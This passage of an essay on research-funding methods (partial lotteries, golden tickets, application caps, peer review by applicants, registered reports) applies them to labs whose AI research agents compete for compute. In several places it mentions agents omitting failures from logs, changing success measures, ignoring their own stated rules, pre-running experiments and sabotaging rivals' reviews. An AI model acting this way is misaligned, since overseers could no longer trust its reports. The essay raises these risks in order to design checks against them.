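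None of this proves that AI caused the differences. Scientists may rely on it more for safe projects, which NIH might have favored anyway. The two universities may also be unusual, and the publication figures cover only the first year or two of each grant.

Bulla and Mikula report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that only about 5% of proposals for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships now score below the 70% quality threshold, compared with about 20% in earlier years. The drop coincided with the spread of language models, though the timing alone doesn't rule out other causes.

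Reviewers' disagreements matter more when proposals' scores are closer together. In the example with three reviewers, reliability was 0.50. If AI halves the variance between proposals and the reviewers' errors stay the same, reliability falls to 0.33.

Polished writing used to be evidence of a sound plan because it took effort and skill. Suppose half of all applicants have sound plans, and 80% of those applicants write polished proposals, compared with 30% of the rest. A polished proposal then has a 73% chance of being sound. If AI raises both figures to 95%, that chance drops to 50%, the same as before the reviewer read the proposal. Applicants who adopt AI early can benefit while reviewers still treat polish as a sign of quality. That might explain part of the difference at NIH, and if so, the difference should shrink as more applicants use AI.

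Research agents are already at the end of this process, because a model writes every proposal. Differences in polish between proposals reflect the model, its instructions or the number of drafts, none of which is much evidence of how good the plan is.

Human panels may respond by relying more on track records and preliminary data. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (2026), Trattner and LaRosa warn that these partly reflect who received money before. They cite a Dutch study of early-career applicants with nearly identical scores on either side of a funding cutoff. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers. Better research didn't explain the gap, which arose partly because the losers applied less often.

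Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants, which reviewers would judge by how much uncertainty each grant resolves. A pilot experiment would serve the same purpose for a lab's agents.

### Reruns, logs and rejected proposals

A funder rarely learns what a rejected project would have produced, so neither analysis of the NIH data can show how many excellent applications the reviewers turned down. A lab can estimate what its reviewers missed by running a random sample of the proposals they rejected. If 100 proposals compete and the lab funds 10, pilots of another 10 drawn from the remaining 90 would soon begin to show whether the ranking predicts which proposals succeed.

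A lab can also run the same agent on the same plan several times to see whether it succeeded by luck, which a funder can't do with a five-year project. As Cai and colleagues' repeated runs showed, a single outcome may be weak evidence about the plan, and so about the reviewer who approved it.

Preliminary results from AI agents are also easier to check. A human panel normally has to trust the applicant's account of them, including how many earlier attempts failed. A lab can check an agent's account against the logs, which also show whether the agent changed its measure of success. The lab needs a separate program to collect those logs, because an agent that controls the record could leave out the failures.

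Getting these advantages takes compute. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between scores and results, a lab would need about 85 finished projects. For a correlation of 0.09, like the one Fang and colleagues found, it would need almost 1,000. The lab could reasonably stop long before that, because scores with such a weak correlation would hardly improve its choices. In the earlier model of 100 proposals and one grant, these scores would raise the winner's expected quality from 0 to only about 0.2, compared with 2.51 for a perfect ranking.

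## Trials of other ways to fund research

When reviewers can't tell which of the good proposals are best, a funder can stop asking them to choose. Some funders now draw lots, limit applications, or have applicants review each other's proposals. Others approve a study before anyone knows its result, or fund researchers for longer and focus less on single projects.

### Drawing lots among good proposals

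In a partial lottery, reviewers screen out weak proposals and the funder draws the winners from the rest. *Research Funding* (Fang and Casadevall, 2016) proposed one for NIH. If the budget covered 10% of applications, reviewers would pick the best 20% to 30%, and a computer would draw the winners from those. Losing applications would stay in for the next draw four months later, and each researcher could enter only one application at a time.

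With a pool of 25%, an application would have a 40% chance in each draw and a 78% chance over a year of three draws. In practice, unsuccessful applications would accumulate in the pool and lower the odds for every application.

Fang and Casadevall argue that reviewers can recognize infeasible or badly conceived work but can't rank the best proposals, so attempts to rank them add cost and bias. NIH's review center was spending $110 million a year on about 75,000 applications, or roughly $1,500 each. A lab whose model reviewers cost a few cents would save almost nothing by drawing lots instead of ranking. The better reason for it to draw lots is that extra polish doesn't improve a proposal's chances once it is in the pool.

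The lottery also discards any information in the scores about which proposals in the pool are better. In the earlier model of 100 proposals and one grant, with a polish variance of 4, funding the top score gives an expected quality of 1.12, while drawing at random from the top 20 gives 0.62. The lottery would match funding the top score only if it discouraged enough rewriting to cut the variance of polish from 4 to about 0.5. That seems unlikely, because agents would still polish their proposals to get into the pool.

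*Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent* also objects that applicants would develop their ideas less thoroughly under a lottery. Whether they would depends on what a proposal needs to enter the draw. In the simulations of *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, lotteries reduced false discoveries when proposals were first screened for rigorous methods. A lab could admit only proposals with a complete analysis plan, a fair baseline and code that runs.

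### Drawing only among near ties

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses lotteries more sparingly. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, describe a statistical method for deciding which proposals belong in the draw. It estimates each proposal's true quality $\theta_i$ from the panel's scores, allowing for strict and lenient reviewers, and then calculates an expected rank:

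$$ER_i = 1+\sum_{k\neq i}\Pr(\theta_i\le\theta_k)$$

Suppose A has an 80% chance of being better than B and a 90% chance of being better than C, and B has a 60% chance of being better than C. A's expected rank is $1+0.2+0.1=1.3$. B's is 2.2 and C's is 2.5, so B and C are nearly tied.

The funder sets a provisional line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. Each proposal has a range that contains its true rank with 50% probability. If that range includes the line, the proposal goes into the lottery.

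Heyard and colleagues applied this method to 79 fellowship proposals that five panels had discussed in 2020. Three panels needed no lottery. The medical panel could fund seven of its 14 proposals, and the method selected five, rejected five and chose two of the other four by lottery. Across all five panels, only eight proposals entered a lottery.

The 50% range was a political choice to keep the lotteries small, and a 95% range would have put more proposals into them. The method also ranks proposals slightly better than simple averages do. In simulations with 50 proposals and ten reviewers, the typical ranking error fell from about 2.1 places to 1.9.

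A lab could apply this method to its model reviewers' scores without changing anything else. But the ranges come only from disagreement among the reviewers. If nine copies of one model all prefer the same polished proposal, its range will be narrow, and the lab will fund it without a draw.

### What happened when funders drew lots

The British Academy, which funds humanities and social science research in the UK, began drawing lots for its small grants in 2022. About 60% of applications pass the quality threshold and enter the draw. Applications rose by about 70%, from around 600 to more than 1,100 in a round, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In the 2025–26 awards, it funded 244 of more than 1,200 applications, so a proposal that reached the draw had roughly a one-in-three chance of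 funding.

Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage increased their share of applications from 13% to 19% and their share of awards from 11% to 17%. The gap between the two shares stayed at two points, so most of the gain in awards came from a change in who applied. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028 because three years was too short to judge the research itself.

A lab should expect applications to grow in the same way, but much faster. Human applicants had to hear about the lottery and write a proposal, while an operator can enter another hundred proposals in an afternoon and gain another chance of winning with each one that passes the screen.

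The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, ran a more informative trial in its program for risky ideas, which offered up to €120,000 per project. From 2017, a jury picked the 15 to 20 best proposals in each round. The foundation then drew the same number by lot from all the eligible proposals, including those the jury had already picked. The foundation reports that in the first round, 594 applications led to a shortlist of 119, and 85 entered the draw.

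Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* reports that 60% of projects in each group led to publications, and that patent applications didn't differ either. The foundation cites these figures in reply to critics who warned at a 2022 conference that funding would become arbitrary. The figures are reassuring, but if each group had 60 projects, for example, chance could hide a difference of 17 percentage points. Whether a project published anything is also a crude measure for a program that was looking for breakthroughs.

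Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has chosen among screened proposals by lottery. Because chance decided who won, researchers could compare winners with losers as in a medical trial. They followed 88 applicants for an average of 3.8 years. The winners published about 5% less, but the plausible range was from a third less to 39% more. Philip Clarke, who worked on the study, called the results inconclusive, according to the Oxford research center HERC.

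Funders can also hold the lottery before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) describes a German program in which reviewers read only the proposals that had already won a draw. This cost an estimated 68% less than ordinary review.

That order could suit a lab if pilots are the step that uses the most compute. In the 100-proposal model, suppose the lab has enough compute for 20 pilots, each with an error variance of 1. If it draws the 20 at random and funds the one with the best result, the winner's expected quality is 1.32, compared with 1.12 from reading all 100 and running no pilots. If it instead pilots the 20 proposals with the best text scores, expected quality rises to about 1.8, so even badly contaminated scores are worth using to choose the pilots. The random draw's one advantage is that its 1.32 doesn't fall as the agents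 get better at writing.

### Random awards as a test of the reviewers

Double selection gave the Volkswagen Foundation a fair comparison between its jury's picks and random picks from the same pool, which most funders lack. If the jury's picks do no better, the jury's last round of deliberation isn't helping.

A funder can learn more from a lottery when the draw includes a wider range of proposals. The four medical proposals in the Swiss example had nearly the same expected rank, so comparing their results would barely test whether higher scores predict better research. Volkswagen's draw, by contrast, included every eligible proposal. A lab that wants to test its reviewers therefore needs a wide draw for at least part of its budget, although this funds more weak proposals. It could keep the Swiss method for most grants and draw one or two from the whole pool. The random experiments suggested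 earlier, on proposals the reviewers had rejected, would also test the reviewers.

Extra money can also test whether a funding cutoff selects better projects. When the US government's 2009 stimulus briefly raised budgets, NIH's heart, lung and blood institute funded 165 projects that would otherwise have missed the cutoff, along with 458 that met it. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports that the two groups did not clearly differ in citation impact per dollar. A lab with idle GPUs over a weekend could run the same test by giving them to proposals that missed its cutoff.

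### Letting one reviewer overrule the rest

In July 2026 the White House published a report on science funding that recommends more support for individual scientists and funding methods beyond "slow consensus peer review" (*OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery*, 2026). One of these methods is the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer back a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. McKenzie's *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (2026) reports that agencies had 90 days to plan new ways of awarding money.

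Supporters of golden tickets believe that averaging buries bold ideas, and that a lone enthusiast may see something the others missed. Wang tested this on 10,625 papers that the ICLR conference had rejected. The test imagines that the conference had room for a few more papers, equal to 10% of those it accepted, and asks which rule would have picked the ones that later earned the most citations:

| Rule for picking among rejected papers | Average citation percentile, compared with a lottery |
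|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | +1.9 |
| One reviewer far more enthusiastic than the rest | −1.1 |

The last two figures are not clearly different from zero. Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers. The two papers in each pair had the same average score, but only one had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. Papers with such a reviewer and papers without one had practically the same number of citations.

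This is evidence against golden tickets, but it isn't decisive. Wang could find citation records for only 70% of the papers, and citations partly measure attention. The scores also can't show how reviewers would use a real ticket, because they might draw on knowledge that their scores don't reflect. The Danish foundation Villum has given each reviewer a golden ticket since 2017, but the published study covers how grantees perceived risk, not how their research turned out.

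The result also gives little support for piloting whatever reviewers disagree about. A lab looking for one breakthrough might still try this, because Wang measured average results and not the best ones.

A research agent has to fool only one reviewer to win a golden ticket, a problem that the debate about funding human researchers has mostly ignored. If a weak proposal has a 20% chance of fooling each of five independent reviewers, it has a 67% chance of fooling at least one and a 6% chance of fooling a majority. Giving each reviewer only one ticket limits how many bad proposals get through, but the agents would compete for those tickets with their most persuasive work.

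A separate White House proposal would make peer review advisory and give political appointees final approval, according to Scientific American's *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final approval*. This would also depart from consensus, but it has little to do with bold ideas.

### The cost of competing

Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom examined the waste in grant competitions in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2019). In their model, each researcher has an idea of a certain value and chooses how much effort to put into the proposal. The funder picks the best proposals, so a researcher who wins a grant through extra effort takes it from another. When few applicants can win, the value lost to preparing proposals can equal the value of the funded research.

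In a simplified version, 100 agents compete for ten grants, and the values of their projects are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A proposal of a given standard takes every agent the same effort. Competition raises the standard until the tenth-best agent, whose project is worth 90, barely gains by meeting it. Each of the ten winners therefore puts in effort worth about 90.

If the lab instead draws the ten winners from the top 50, each entrant has a one-in-five chance. The weakest has a project worth 50, so it will spend at most 10, and the standard settles at 10.

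| | Ten best proposals win | Ten drawn from the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per applicant | 90 | 10 |
| Total spending on proposals | 900 | 500 |
| Value of the funded projects | 950 | 750 |
| Value minus spending | 50 | 250 |

The lottery funds worse projects but wastes much less effort. The example exaggerates the waste, because in Gross and Bergstrom's model a better idea takes less effort to write up well. Some of the effort may be useful, for example when writing the proposal exposes a flaw in the plan.

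Writing a proposal takes a research agent little compute. The waste would come from writing a hundred drafts to please a stand-in reviewer, or from running pilots chosen for how they will look. Agents also might not respond to a lottery. Humans spend less time on an application when their odds are worse, but a model instructed to write the best possible proposal may do the same work whatever its chances. The lab can limit the tokens and GPU time each agent may use on a proposal, whereas NIH can't limit the hours its applicants work on theirs.

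### Limits on applications

NIH once allowed only two submissions of the same project, which Fang and Casadevall call one of its most controversial policies. Some programs funded as few as 6% of applications at the time, and researchers whose good projects were rejected twice had to wait 37 months before trying again. NIH later let them resubmit these projects as new applications.

In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health capped applications at six a year for each principal investigator, after some people filed large numbers of applications, some of them apparently written by AI. One researcher had filed more than 40 in a single round.

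A cap of six would only partly limit what an agent gains by rewording one idea. In the earlier example, the best of ten versions scored about 8 points above the idea's average, and the best of six would still score about 6 points above it. The lab would also have to reject near-duplicates and apply the cap to each operator rather than each agent, because agents are easy to copy.

Caps also force applicants to choose among their own ideas. That is useful if they know which are best, but the models in Kanke's study had little ability to tell. If an agent has 20 ideas and submits six at random, the best of the six will average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.87 for the best of all 20. A cap may still be worth that loss if full review or pilots are expensive. If reviews cost four cents each, a lab might do better to accept all the ideas, remove duplicates and limit how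 many from each operator get a pilot.

### Applicants who review each other

Astronomers have a similar shortage, with too few nights on large telescopes to meet demand. Some observatories now ask applicants to review each other's proposals, and the approach has spread to grants, as the Volkswagen Foundation's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* explains. This approach always supplies enough reviewers, because every applicant is also a reviewer.

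The foundation compared review by applicants with review by an ordinary panel on the same 140 proposals, and set aside money to fund both sets of winners. According to *Applicants as reviewers*, 323 applicants each reviewed four or five proposals. The applicants chose ten proposals and the eight-member panel chose eleven, with three in common. Two random selections of those sizes would have had about one in common.

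The applicants' choices were not very stable. When the researchers resampled the reviews, an average of 5.5 of the ten winners would have kept their grants. Differences between reviewers explained 20% of the variation in scores, while differences between proposals explained only 9%. With about ten reviews per proposal, that implies a reliability of roughly 0.5, which ordinary panels reach with three to five reviews.

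Applicants can also improve their own chances by marking down rivals. *An experiment with Distributed Peer Review* (Denecke, 2025) lists gaming and the theft of ideas among the foundation's reservations. In a pool of 140 applicants with ten grants, an applicant in eleventh place who reviews five proposals has a 32% chance of being assigned at least one of the top ten. If 20 agents compete for two grants and each reviews five proposals, the agent in third place has a 47% chance of reviewing at least one of the two ahead of it. The trial ranked proposals by a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme scores and so limits the effect of one hostile review, but not of several.

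Michael Merrifield and Donald Saari, who proposed the system for telescopes in 2009, suggested rewarding applicants whose rankings match everyone else's. This could backfire among research agents, because copies of one model agree with each other without any effort, and an agent that recognizes a good but unusual idea would lose by saying so.

A safer design would split the applicants into two groups with separate budgets and have each group review the other's proposals. No agent could then gain by marking a proposal down, though two operators could still trade favors across the groups. Agents can also steal an idea faster than people can, so the lab should log each proposal before anyone else reads it and credit the idea to the agent that filed it first.

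### Approving a study before its result is known

All of these methods leave researchers with a reason to oversell their results afterwards. Some journals address this with registered reports, in which reviewers judge the question and methods before the study begins, and the journal promises to publish the result whatever it is.

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. If the true rate for ordinary studies was also 44%, and journals published every positive result, then they must have published only about 3% of the negative ones.

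The share of hypotheses that are true probably differs between the two formats, because researchers choose which one to use. Many of the registered reports were replications, and researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt. Still, it is hard to believe that ordinary psychologists' hypotheses are right 96% of the time.

A lab could copy this quite closely. Each agent would file its hypothesis, baseline, measure and threshold for success before getting compute, and a separate program would apply the threshold afterwards. The agent's next grant would depend on whether it followed the plan, not on whether the result was positive. This would have caught the agent that wrote a rule for qualifying its conclusion and then ignored it in the abstract.

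An agent could cheat by running the experiment before filing the plan. Journals can rarely detect this, but a lab that controls the cluster can check its job records. A bigger drawback is that a promise to finish every study would waste GPU time on experiments that are clearly failing, so the plan should include criteria for stopping early.

The agent still has to get the plan approved, and it can oversell the question's importance as easily as before. Registration does more to keep the lab from being misled about the results of work it has already funded than to help it choose what to fund.

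### Longer grants and lucky starts

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's more generous approach in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The institute funds biologists for five years or more, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first renewal. NIH grants of the time were shorter, tied to a specific project, and hard to renew after a failure.

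The researchers compared 73 Hughes investigators with similar scientists who had won early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH. The Hughes investigators published about 39% more papers, and nearly twice as many in the most-cited 1%. They also had more failures, which fits with their taking more risks. Wang calls this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work. But the institute picks people it expects to do well and gives them prestige and a lot of money, so tolerance of failure may not explain the whole difference.

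Long grants give agents fewer chances to promote themselves, since each might apply only once every hundred experiments. But they can't be applied to agents unchanged, because an agent on one long run tends to keep refining its first approach, as in Cai and colleagues' tests. A lab should probably give the long grant to the line of research and restart the agents working on it.

According to Trattner and LaRosa, Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon have proposed that funders pay more attention to investigators and their past work. But the Dutch study of near-winners suggests that an investigator's record partly reflects earlier funding. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found much the same among UK applicants with comparable backgrounds. Applicants who won funding later attracted far more research money than those who did not, but the two groups'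 publications and citations did not differ significantly.

The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect, in which early success brings more success regardless of merit. The danger is even greater among research agents because two copies of one model differ mostly in luck and in what they happened to try first, while two scientists with different records may differ in ability.

Suppose two identical agents each start with one grant, and each agent's chance of winning the next grant equals its share of past grants. After many rounds, the first agent's share is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 100%. There is therefore a 40% chance that one agent will hold more than 80% of all the grants, a record that will look like proof of talent even though the agents are identical.

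Asaria and colleagues let the designer of Research City decide whether judges see an applicant's reputation. If judges do see it, the design adds a lottery among proposals near the funding line. In the example with two agents, giving half of the grants at random would be enough to bring both shares back toward 50% over time.
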